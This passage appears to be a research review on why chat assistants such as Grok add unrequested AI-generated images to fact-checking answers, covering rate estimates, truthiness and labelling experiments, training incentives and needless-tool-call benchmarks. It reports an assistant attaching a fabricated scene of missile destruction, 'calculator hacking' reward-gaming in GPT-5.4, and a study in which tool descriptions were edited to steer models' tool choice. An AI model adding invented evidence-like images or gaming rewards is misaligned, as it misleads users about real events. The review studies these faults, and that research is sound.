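The 2.5% comes from a study of sexualised images of real people made without consent, and it includes every poster and photo edit that users asked for. The rate of unrequested images among all replies can therefore be no higher than 2.5%, and is probably much lower. The rate among fact-checking answers could be far higher than 2.5%. If a fifth of the conversations were fact checks, and every image was unrequested and appeared in a fact check, the rate there would be about 13%.

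Turning this ceiling into an estimate would require someone to go through the 51,477 conversations and decide which were fact checks and whether the user had wanted a picture. No published study appears to have done this for Grok or any other assistant. A language model could do the first pass, but people would need to check its work. In Fontana and colleagues' study, a model initially flagged 2,643 conversations as containing the abuse they were looking for, but their final estimate, which also drew on human annotation, was about 1,500. If a grader wrongly labelled just 1% of the images as unrequested, it would create about 500 false cases, or 25 per 100,000 conversations, which is not far below the real rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. Picking out the fact checks first would remove most of these errors.

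The estimate also depends on how the sample is drawn. Fontana and colleagues visited Grok's page of replies at random times and took the 20 or so latest conversations. This gives a quiet hour as much weight as a busy one, and could under-represent the rush of questions after a missile strike. Mei and colleagues instead collected more replies in the hours when people used Grok more. They also found that 15% of the replies were no longer retrievable after 48 hours, usually because the user had deleted the original request, so researchers counting images need to save them promptly.

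Mei and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of how many cases there might be to find. In the last week of August 2025, they observed 7.1 million posts calling on Grok, which answers about 62% of such requests. If about a fifth of the answers were fact checks, Grok was writing more than 900,000 of them a week. At GPT-5.4's real rate of calculator hacking, over 300 of these a week would contain an unrequested image, compared with about 16 at the rate OpenAI had forecast. Few people would see most of these images, since half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days.

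A count on this scale is feasible. Fontana and colleagues collected about 60,000 conversations a day, of which perhaps 12,000 would be fact checks. One day would therefore yield more than the 8,500 replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault as common as calculator hacking. Collecting 8,500 answers about whether pictures and clips are authentic would take about two weeks.

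## Experiments on how pictures change belief in a claim

No published experiment appears to have tested how an AI-generated scene in a chatbot's fact check affects the reader. The nearest evidence comes from psychology experiments on photographs shown beside trivia claims and from newer work on AI-generated pictures in social media posts.

### Photographs that illustrate a claim without supporting it

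People are more likely to accept the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when it appears next to a photograph of macadamias. Psychologists call such a picture nonprobative, meaning that it is related to the claim but gives no evidence for it. The resulting shift towards answering "true" is called the truthiness effect.

*Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012) showed in four experiments with students in New Zealand and Canada that a photograph can make a claim more believable without providing evidence for it. In the first two experiments, 92 and 48 participants saw about 80 celebrity names one at a time, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. Some participants had three seconds to decide whether "This famous person is alive" was true, and the rest judged "This famous person is dead".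 Photographs made participants more likely to answer "true" to either claim, so a picture of a politician at a podium could make them more likely to believe he was dead. The effect occurred mainly with celebrities they did not know well.

The researchers measured this readiness as response bias:

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

$H$ is the share of true claims a person judges true, $F$ is the share of false claims the person judges true, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A lower $c$ means the person says "true" more readily, whether or not the claim is true. The effect sizes were 0.05 and 0.19 in partial η², the share of otherwise unexplained variance that the photographs account for.

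In another experiment, with 54 students, short descriptions such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium" worked about as well as the photographs. The last experiment, with 70 students, used trivia and found the effect mostly for difficult questions. Newman and colleagues suspect that any related detail, in words or pictures, helps people think of apparent reasons to believe whatever claim they are considering.

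If that is right, a decorative picture in a verification answer could strengthen either a true or a false belief. A cartoon fire engine might make an assistant's answer about the location of a fire slightly more convincing, whether the assistant correctly says Glasgow or wrongly says Tel Aviv. A reader who is still thinking about the original rumour might instead believe the rumour more. Removing the picture would not eliminate the risk, since a vivid paragraph might have the same effect.

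The effect can also last after the picture is gone. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), Fenn and colleagues had people judge the same claims again 48 hours later without photographs, and the effect had barely faded. According to 1Cademy, a site of shared study notes, a 2019 study of social media by Fenn and colleagues found that people were also more likely to share claims that came with such photographs. The site's notes include no figures.

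### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

Truthiness is a small effect. In *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, King-Nyberg (2025) estimates its typical size at about a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's $d$ = 0.20) and warns that publication bias may have inflated this estimate. The thesis adds six preregistered experiments with about 1,750 participants. Five found the effect, mostly with $d$ between 0.2 and 0.3, and one did not.

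In the fourth of these experiments, with 202 students, photographs raised the share of claims judged true from 63% to 66%. Repetition had a far larger effect, raising the share from 56% among students reading the claims for the first time to 73% among those who had read them earlier in the session. Repeating a false rumour throughout an answer may therefore do more damage than the picture beside it, although fact checks usually repeat a rumour to deny it, whereas the trivia experiments repeated claims without denying them.

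Several findings suggest the effect might be weaker still in a fact check. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) found no truthiness when each participant saw claims only with photographs or only without them. The effect seems to need a contrast. A picture would stand out to someone who has had weeks of text-only replies from an assistant, but someone asking a single question would have nothing to compare it with. However, King-Nyberg says this experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

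*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Cardwell and colleagues in which photographs increased belief in positive claims but not negative ones. Photographs may therefore not increase belief in a very negative claim, such as one about a missile strike on a city.

The most direct challenge comes from Nadarevic and colleagues' own three experiments, which varied pictures and found no effect on belief, even in the third, which used simulated social media posts. Credible sources and repetition both had strong effects. However, they planned for at least 60 participants per experiment, which is enough to detect a moderate effect but not to reliably detect one of 0.2. *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, by Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, also found that photographs did not increase "true" responses, although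 misinformation itself had a robust effect.

So decoration probably does little harm on its own. How far the reader trusts the assistant is likely to matter much more.

### Generated scenes that look like evidence

A photorealistic picture of a street with a building in flames appears to show the event in question. A preregistered experiment, *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), found that people were more likely to believe false headlines when the accompanying AI images were realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. Trivia experiments deliberately exclude such pictures, so their figure of 0.2 is probably too low for a picture like the synthetic destruction in Grok's reply to Tal Hagin.

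AI-altered pictures can also change what people remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) had 200 Americans look through 24 images for two minutes, play Pac-Man for another two, and then view a second set. One group of 50 saw the same images again. Another saw them after the researchers had altered 12 with Photoshop's AI tools, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing the time of day. A third group saw five-second AI videos made from the original images, and a fourth saw videos made from the altered ones. Everyone then answered questions about the originals.

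| Second set of images | False memories, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Originals again | 2.3 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.8 |
| AI-altered images | 3.8 |
| AI videos of the altered images | 4.6 |

People who saw videos of altered images were also more confident in their false memories than people who saw the original images again (5.4 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale).

This result applies best to someone who submits a photograph and gets back an altered version, which xAI's image tool makes possible. Most people asking about war footage did not witness the event, but they have usually watched the clip and could mix up a generated scene with it. The experiment tested memory within minutes, so it does not establish how long such confusion lasts.

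All four groups saw the label "AI-enhanced image" on the second set. The label did not prevent false memories, and there was no unlabelled group to show whether it reduced them. It also did not specify what had changed, which viewers would need to know to discount the alteration.

### Whether a label undoes the effect

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated. On average, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

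How much a label reduced belief depended on its wording. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14, about half as much as one saying the media had been "altered, manipulated, or fabricated". In the second, a label saying both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain label had little effect on people's stated willingness to share or like the post, which matters for Grok because its answers on X are public and easy to share.

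Every post in those experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, also used true claims. They asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge 24 posts, which covered every combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw some wrong labels.

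For false claims with AI images, the chance of a correct judgement was 84.9% with a label and 82.1% without. But people in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seem to have judged a claim by whether its image was labelled. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured as $z(H) - z(F)$, was slightly lower, at 0.41 compared with 0.47 in the group without labels.

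Two other studies found similar side effects. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had 11,044 participants, labels on AI images reduced belief in political news posts even when the posts were true, and labelling only some of the images made the rest seem more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users a mix of real and AI-generated pictures. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images about a fifth as much.

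These side effects could cause two problems for fact-checking. Grok's best-documented mistake during the Iran war was misidentifying real footage, such as footage of the Glasgow fire. Real footage has no AI label, so readers who are used to seeing labels elsewhere may trust it a little more. And if most of an assistant's answers are right, as in NPR's test, labelled pictures will mostly appear beside correct verdicts, and may make readers doubt those verdicts. An assistant can avoid both problems by leaving the picture out.

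None of these four studies compared labelled pictures with text alone. They show that a label can weaken belief in a post with an AI image, but not that it lowers belief to what it would have been without the image. Experiments with fake videos give some reason to doubt that it does. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed 673 participants, across three experiments, a fake video of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. The video still influenced participants even when a warning beforehand had told them it was fake.

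Labels on text have even less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Telling them that an AI had written the message did not significantly change how persuasive it was. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that flatters its users. Detailed warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

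A plausible reason for the difference is that an argument can be good no matter who wrote it, but a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it at the scene. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is therefore a poor substitute for a label on the picture.

### Charts, annotated originals and invented scenes

Visuals can make a fact check's correction clearer or easier to remember, which is a good argument for using some formats. A chart can show how a misleading figure compares with the full series, and a map can show how far Glasgow Central is from the place in a rumour. An annotated still from a clip can circle a shopfront that also appears in older photographs of the street. Each gives the reader something to check against a source.

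A photorealistic image of the supposed event gives readers no information they can check. Even strong evidence that charts help people remember corrections would not justify adding such an image. A rule for assistants can permit diagrams while excluding invented scenes.

A picture could also make a correct answer less persuasive by making it look less credible. *Debunking health myths on the internet* measured people's belief in four myths before and after they read debunking articles. The more credible readers found an article, the more their belief changed, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.38. This doesn't prove that credibility caused the change, since people who already doubted a myth may have found the article more credible. But generated images do seem to reduce credibility. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which generated news images reduced trust in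 the organisation using them, compared with photographs. Readers responded better to an explanation that the image protected someone's privacy than to a simple disclaimer, but the explanation did not eliminate the loss of trust.

### An experiment on chatbot answers

Experiments on chatbot answers have varied features other than pictures. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), for example, found that people trusted answers more when they came with citations. A similar experiment could test pictures by giving people the same verification answer in five versions: text only, with a retrieved photograph, with a cartoon, with a photorealistic generated scene, and with that scene labelled. Half the participants would get a correct verdict and half a wrong one, because a picture that makes both verdicts more convincing would help the first group but mislead the second.

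If the effect is as small as truthiness, the experiment would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ = 0.2 between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 392$$

people, or roughly 3,900 for all ten combinations of version and verdict. Participants should also read a few text-only answers first, as regular users of an assistant will have done, since truthiness tends to disappear when there is no contrast.

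## Why a model calls a generator nobody asked for

No published experiment appears to have traced an unrequested image to its cause. Researchers have measured several likely causes separately, but mostly with other tools or with pictures found by search. Applying their results to generated images in fact checks requires inference, and some of the inferences are much weaker than others.

### The choice between a picture and plain text

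Zeng and colleagues model a tool call as a choice between answering from memory and calling a tool first. Each option has a utility:

$$U = R \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}) - \lambda C$$

$R$ is the reward for a correct answer, and $\mathbb{1}(\text{correct})$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. $C$ is the cost of the option, such as the number of calls, and $\lambda$ is the weight that training gives to cost. Calling the tool is the better choice only if

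$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{memory}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{memory}})$$

If training ignores cost, $\lambda$ is zero, and a gain of one in 10,000 is enough to justify a call.

This rule alone does not explain an unrequested image. A picture of a burning street can't make "Glasgow" a more accurate answer, so the gain is zero. The picture must add to the reward in some other way, most plausibly by pleasing the people who rate replies during training. Suppose a reply earns 1 if the rater approves and 0 otherwise, and each picture costs a penalty $k$. Adding a picture then pays if

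$$p_{\text{picture}} - p_{\text{text}} > k$$

Suppose a picture raises approval from 70% to 74%. If approval earns 1 and disapproval 0, the picture adds 0.04 to the average reward, so a penalty below 0.04 won't discourage it. If disapproval earns −1 instead, the picture adds 0.08. Zeng and colleagues used rewards of +1 and −1 in one experiment and deducted 0.05 per call, which would be too little to discourage this picture.

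The rule describes what training favours, but the model doesn't work through it before each reply. It picks tokens at random according to learned probabilities, so it sometimes takes an option that training disfavours. If plain text is 3,000 times as likely as an image call, about one reply in 3,000 will still include an image, which is roughly how often calculator hacking occurred in GPT-5.4. Rare unrequested images can therefore appear without a general preference for pictures, as long as training hasn't pushed the probability of a call close to zero.

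### Rewards that ignore needless calls

An outcome-only reward for fact-checking might score just the verdict. The answer "Glasgow" would then receive the same reward with or without a fake image of a burning street below it, so training would not discourage the model from adding the image.

The evidence for this comes from mathematics, where Zeng and colleagues found that models rewarded only for outcomes called a Python interpreter increasingly often, and more than the researchers estimated was necessary for correct answers. Penalizing each call reduced the number. But Python can turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the reward encouraged these models to start using it. For images, the missing penalty explains why a habit of generating them would survive training, but not how it would begin.

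Some researchers train models to illustrate their answers. *LLM-I* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an image search, an image generator, code for drawing charts and an image editor. Each training prompt had a label for the number of images allowed, and part of the reward depended on following it. If the label required an exact number, each extra image reduced this part by 0.3. If it banned images, including one reduced this part to zero. If it set no limit, any number of images earned the full score. Other parts of the reward covered the quality and relevance of the images, so an irrelevant one could still lower the total. A developer could add the missing penalty by putting the "no images" label on fact checks.

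Guo and colleagues also expected a model to favour the generator, because image search and code fail more often and the model might learn to avoid them. To counter this, they added prompts that required these tools, but they did not measure how strong the preference would have been without those prompts. It could be strong in a fact check about breaking news, because a search for an hour-old clip may find nothing, while a generator almost always returns a picture.

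An optional procedure in *LLM-I* could have a similar effect. When a draft answer calls for an image, software queries both an image search and an image generator, and another model picks the picture that best fits the text. The generated picture has an advantage because it was made to fit the text. If the draft wrongly said that a missile had hit Tel Aviv, a synthetic scene of destruction would probably match it better than a photograph of an undamaged street. There is no evidence that Grok works this way, but the result would resemble Tal Hagin's exchange.

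### Whether people prefer illustrated answers

Companies commonly train assistants on people's choices between pairs of replies. If people choose illustrated replies more often, training will favour pictures.

People often prefer responses with images in direct comparisons. Tavakoli, Castiglia and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Modality Preferences in Search Clarification*, showed crowdworkers questions a search engine might ask to find out what a user meant. The workers preferred text with images in 79% of cases and text alone in 17%. In *Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (2025), 22 participants preferred an AI tutor that used images and four preferred a text-only version, although one participant complained that there were more images than necessary. *Muse* (2024) compared shopping conversations that included product images with versions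 that described the images in words. The conversations with images won 97% of the comparisons.

The advantage can disappear when people rate replies one at a time. Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), in *Do Images Clarify?*, had 36 people answer a search system's questions, half of which came with a picture. Of these people, 61% said they preferred pictures and 25% preferred text alone, yet their average satisfaction ratings were almost identical, at 3.67 out of 5 with pictures and 3.70 without. Their answers also led to better search results without a picture, apparently because they described more in words. A second group of 37, who rewrote search queries instead, did better with pictures.

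*Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (2026) likewise found no difference between an illustrated tutor and a text-only one in how detailed, helpful or clear people rated their answers. Whether training rewards pictures may therefore depend on whether raters compare replies or score them separately.

Most of the pictures in these studies were relevant and came from existing sources. Tavakoli and colleagues compared pictures from a Google search with ones from Stable Diffusion, an early image generator. Annotators preferred the Google picture in 60.2% of cases and the generated one in 12.7%. Generators have improved greatly since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

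In a fact check, a fake photograph might also win approval because it looks like evidence. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from AI models with web search and estimated how strongly various features were associated with winning a vote. Irrelevant citations had almost as strong an association (a coefficient of 0.273) as citations that supported the claim beside them (0.285). This correlation may arise because answers with many citations are better in other ways, and a picture might impress voters less than a citation does.

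The same votes suggest that people are less tolerant of padding in factual answers. Longer answers tended to win, but the coefficient for length was 0.156 on simple factual questions, compared with 0.334 overall. If pictures affect votes the way extra text does, they would gain less approval in a fact check than in a travel guide.

Training examples can also teach a model to add pictures, even when no human votes are involved. In *A High Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built 1.8 million examples of questions answered with text and a generated image. They also trained a judge model that gives each answer four scores: one for the text, two for the image, and one for how well the text and image work together. The last score penalises redundant or irrelevant images, but the judge is not designed to recognise when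 an answer needs no image. A model trained only on such examples would be unlikely to answer a question about a fire in plain text.

### Instructions written for creative work

Tool descriptions strongly influence which tools a model calls. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, pairs of tools that did the same thing. When they added a sentence to one description calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and telling the model to use it whenever possible, both models used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than 11. The order of the tools also mattered. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

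A company might describe its image generator as something to use whenever a visual would improve the reply. That advice is sensible for birthday cards and recipes, but the model also sees it during a fact check, and it doesn't rule out generating an image of a burning street. The description could therefore lead to an unrequested image, though this is an inference. Faghih and colleagues measured how wording moves calls from one tool to another, and every question in their tests needed a tool. Their results don't establish that wording can cause a call when plain text would do.

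Training can spread a creative habit in a similar way. Suppose a picture raises approval by 20 percentage points in a quarter of conversations, such as those about recipes and travel, and lowers it by 2 points in the rest. Always adding a picture then raises average approval by 3.5 points:

$$0.25 \times 20 - 0.75 \times 2 = 3.5$$

Adding pictures only where people like them would raise it by 5 points, so training also rewards telling the two kinds of conversation apart. But if few of the training conversations are fact checks, a model could do well overall without learning to treat fact checks as an exception.

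### Requests about pictures and requests for pictures

"Does this photo show Tel Aviv?" and "Show me a photo of Tel Aviv" share most of their words. Someone asking about a clip may also describe the scene in detail, as the novelist using Gemini did when it generated pictures too early. A model may therefore sometimes mistake a question about a picture for a request to generate one, although no published test appears to have measured how often.

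Even a model that rarely makes this mistake could produce mostly unwanted images, because so few people checking a claim want a new picture. Suppose 1% of verification requests do call for one. The model detects that wish 95% of the time, and gives a false alarm for 5% of the other requests. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 call for an image and the model makes 95 of them. It also makes 495 images for the 9,900 people who did not want one. The share of its images that are unwanted is

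$$\frac{495}{495 + 95} \approx 84\%$$

The false-alarm rate makes a large difference:

| False-alarm rate | Wanted images per 10,000 requests | Unwanted images per 10,000 requests | Share unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 9% |

This problem would be hard to notice in a test on creative work. If half the requests called for an image, the same model with the same 5% false-alarm rate would make 19 wanted images for every unwanted one.

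A false-alarm rate of 5% is probably too high for Grok. If a fifth of its conversations were fact checks, that rate would put unrequested images in about 1% of all its conversations. That would be about two-fifths of the images Fontana and colleagues counted, and users presumably requested most of those.

In this example, when a model concludes that a user who asked for verification also wants a picture, there is only a 16% chance that it is right. Making the picture is worthwhile only if a wanted image does more than five times as much good as an unwanted one does harm. That seems unlikely, since a user who wanted a picture can ask again, while a user who mistakes a fake scene for evidence may never find out.

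### Why a generated scene is not evidence of the event

A camera is much more likely to record a burning street if the street is burning, so a genuine photograph is evidence of a fire. A generated picture $G = g(P, \theta, Z)$ has no such connection to the event, because it depends only on the prompt $P$, the generator's trained parameters $\theta$, and random noise $Z$.

Let $E$ stand for what happened in Tel Aviv last night. The generator's training ended before then, and the noise is random, so the event can affect the picture only through the prompt. Once the prompt is fixed, the picture contains no further information about the event:

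$$I(E; G \mid P, \theta) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Given a prompt for missile damage on a Tel Aviv street, the generator is just as likely to produce a given scene if no missile fell as if one did. A reader who knows the prompt should therefore be no more confident that the strike happened after seeing the picture.

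The model may have written the image prompt after a search, so the prompt may contain information about the event. If the search found a reliable report that a bakery had burned down, the picture might show a burning bakery. But the model could instead mention the fire in its answer and link to the report.

Generators that can edit photographs or use search results can preserve true details from the source image, but they still can't add any. In models that generate images natively, the whole conversation may influence the picture, so the conversation replaces $P$ in the formula, and the conclusion is the same.

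None of this requires an experiment as long as the assumptions hold, chiefly that the event happened after training. For older subjects, $\theta$ may contain relevant facts, and a picture could in principle reveal something that the model's text does not.

### Knowledge that appears only in pictures

ChatGPT can draw some film posters much more accurately than it can describe them. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, to reproduce nine famous posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. It had only the film titles and no web search. The researchers used another AI model to write a checklist of details for each poster and mark the results, then verified them by hand. The images failed about 6% of the checklist items, and the descriptions failed 45%.

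In the second Harry Potter poster, for example, Harry holds a sword. ChatGPT described him holding a lit wand and added characters who were not in the poster. The images it generated sometimes had small details wrong but never included invented characters or objects.

OpenAI has not published the full design of the system, so the posters alone can't show where this knowledge is stored. A separate image model could have drawn them using information the language model lacked. Aerni and colleagues therefore ran controlled tests on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, which both handle text and images. They trained the models to draw 600 fictional people by name, changing only the language part of each model. The models then drew the faces accurately, but when asked about the same people's hair, eyes and accessories, they did little better than guessing, even on multiple-choice questions.

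In another test, made-up words stood for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. Both models could draw combinations they had never seen, so they had not just memorised whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, but did worse than chance when asked in words what the position terms meant.

These results show that a generated picture can contain something true that is missing from the text. If someone asked whether a poster for sale had the original design, ChatGPT's drawing might be a better guide than its description. A retrieved copy of the original would be better still, because the reader could check its source.

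The results do not weaken the argument about recent events, because the models could have learned the posters and the fictional faces in training, but not last night's fire. The poster result may not apply to other assistants. Aerni and colleagues left out Grok 3, Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image because none of them could reproduce the posters accurately.

An image generator may well have learned what Glasgow Central Station looks like from photographs in its training data. If asked to show a fire there, it could draw the station correctly and invent the flames. The accurate building would make the fire more convincing, and a reader could not tell from the picture alone which parts were real.

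## Controlled tests of needless tool calls

Researchers can test how a tool changes a model's behaviour by keeping the question fixed and varying the tools available. They have done this mostly with calculators, search engines and databases. No such experiment appears to have tested an image generator during a fact check.

### When every tool is useless

An irrelevance test gives a model a request and one or more tools that can't help with it. The correct response is to call none of them and either answer in words or explain that the tools don't fit.

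Zeng and colleagues tested models on the irrelevance part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. The leading models scored 80.2% on average, so they called a useless tool for about one request in five. Open models averaged 62.5%. The leading models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6, and the open ones came from the Qwen and Llama families. The companies that made those five leading models have all since released newer ones.

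*T-Lens* (2026) later found far fewer needless calls. Most models called a tool for 6 to 11 of the 203 requests that no tool fitted (about 3–5%), but Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model, did so for 68.

Results like these depend heavily on which useless tools the tester picks. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that many tests are too easy because they pair each request with a random tool. The five small open models they tested called a random tool less than 0.2% of the time. They then built 5,050 cases in which the tool was just as useless but its input fields matched the details of the request. In one, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool looks up Nintendo Switch games by title and region. The rate of wrong calls rose to between 10.5% and 41.9%, depending on the model, and reached 90.4%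 with up to four more matching fields.

To check that the matching fields caused the wrong calls, Liu and colleagues replaced one field with another that the request could not fill. Wrong calls fell by 58% for one model and 83% for another.

An image generator may need only a text prompt, and almost any description of a scene will do. The question "Does this clip show a building on fire in Tel Aviv?" already contains one, which could make a generator easy to call by mistake. Liu and colleagues found more errors when more fields matched, so a tool with one field may be less risky than one with five, but they did not test a field that accepts anything.

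A model may also call a tool because its topic is similar to that of the request. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that, in a sample of failed irrelevance tests, the model had called the function closest in topic to the request and filled in details the user had not given. A question about whether a photograph is real is fairly close in topic to a tool that makes photographs.

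### Easy arithmetic with a Python interpreter

Zeng and colleagues also measured needless calls on school-level word problems. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without a tool. The researchers classed a problem as simple for that model if it succeeded at least half the time. They then offered the model a Python interpreter, which it could use or ignore. These are some of the results for the simple problems:

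| Model | Correct without tool | Correct with tool available | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% | 94.2% | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 79.7% | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% | 90.2% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% | 97.6% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 39.4% | 0.70 |

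Across the six leading models (the first six rows), average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4%. On the problems the models usually got wrong unaided, the interpreter raised accuracy from 16.4% to 46.0%. Yet they called the interpreter almost as often on the simple problems (0.53 times on average) as on the difficult ones (0.58).

Only 360 of the 1,319 problems counted as simple for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 1,092 for the far weaker Llama 3.2 3B. A fault in the set-up, such as the answer format, seems a more likely cause than a real weakness at arithmetic.

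GLM-4.6's results suggest that offering a tool may cause errors even in answers where the model doesn't call it. The model made a call in at most 9% of its answers to simple problems, but its accuracy fell by five percentage points. If only answers with a call were affected, more than half of them would have had to change from right to wrong, which is less plausible.

### The same question with and without a tool

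Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, tested whether models call tools they don't need. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, with one tool for each subject. In each pair, one question needed the tool and the other did not. For example, a model needs the astronomy tool, which looks up astronomical data, to give the current distance from Earth to Mars, but not to say which planet is closest to the Sun.

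The main comparison used only the questions that did not need a tool. Each of six models answered them once with no tool and once with the related tool available. The models had no instructions to use or avoid the tool. Overall, correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it available.

| Model | Correct without tool | Correct with unneeded tool | Replies that called it |
|---|---|---|---|
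| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely called the tool, but at least 69% of its replies contained neither a call nor a correct answer. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument for measuring wind, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available. Grok 4.1 Fast called the tool in 16% of trials and still answered every question correctly.

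Call rates and answer quality therefore have to be measured together. Flash-Lite looks much better than Grok on call rate alone, but it failed to answer about three-quarters of the questions. A test that scored only the answers would rate Grok as perfect and miss its needless calls. Tests of fact-checking answers likewise have to record both the verdict and any picture for each reply. An assistant that responds to every question about a clip by saying it can only make pictures has an unrequested-image rate of zero but is useless. Another might correctly identify Glasgow as the location of every fire, yet add a fake image of a burning street below each answer.

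Models tended to do worst in subjects where the unneeded tool was closest to the question. The median model answered 37% of questions about indefinite integrals correctly when it had a tool for definite integrals, compared with 91% for questions about measurement. Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. A short instruction saying that tools are optional recovered most of the lost answers, which supports this explanation. A general assistant with a dozen tools might be less affected than a model with a single narrow one. The researchers also ran each question only once per condition and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, to grade the answers.

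Earlier parts of a conversation also affect whether answers are right. Paturi and colleagues repeated the questions after the tool had been used successfully in the same conversation. This time, 410 of the 1,056 answers that had gone wrong when the tool became available were right again, but another 232 that had stayed right were now wrong.

An irrelevant remark can change whether a model makes a needless tool call. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door to open and a list showing which key worked. The model could also inspect a key first, but this only repeated what was on the list. With no earlier conversation, it made a redundant inspection in 14 of 48 trials. When the task followed a user's remark that penguins are birds and a one-word acknowledgement, it made none in 48. The door opened every time, so the success rate alone would not have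 shown the change.

The order of the tools also mattered in a small follow-up. The model inspected a key first in 9 of 12 trials when the inspection tool was at the top of the list, and in 1 of 12 when it came second. Yin later asked the model to explain some of these first steps, and none of its eight replies mentioned the order. These results come from one model and one artificial task, but a test for unrequested images should still vary the order of the tools and the earlier conversation, since a rate measured only in fresh chats could be misleading.

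### The When2Tool benchmark

A model that never calls a tool gets full marks on an irrelevance test. A benchmark can catch this by also including tasks that require a tool. *ToolFailBench* (2026), for instance, has 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't, and scores missed and unnecessary calls separately.

When2Tool, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, also varies how much the tool is needed. Its 18 simulated environments cover three reasons for calling one:

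- The calculation may be too large. An easy task is adding 20 and 20, and a hard one involves numbers in the trillions.
- The model may not have the fact. An easy question asks for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about an invented event that only the tool knows about.
- The procedure may be too long to follow reliably. It is easy to predict what one line of code will print, but hard to trace a program through 20 rounds of a loop.

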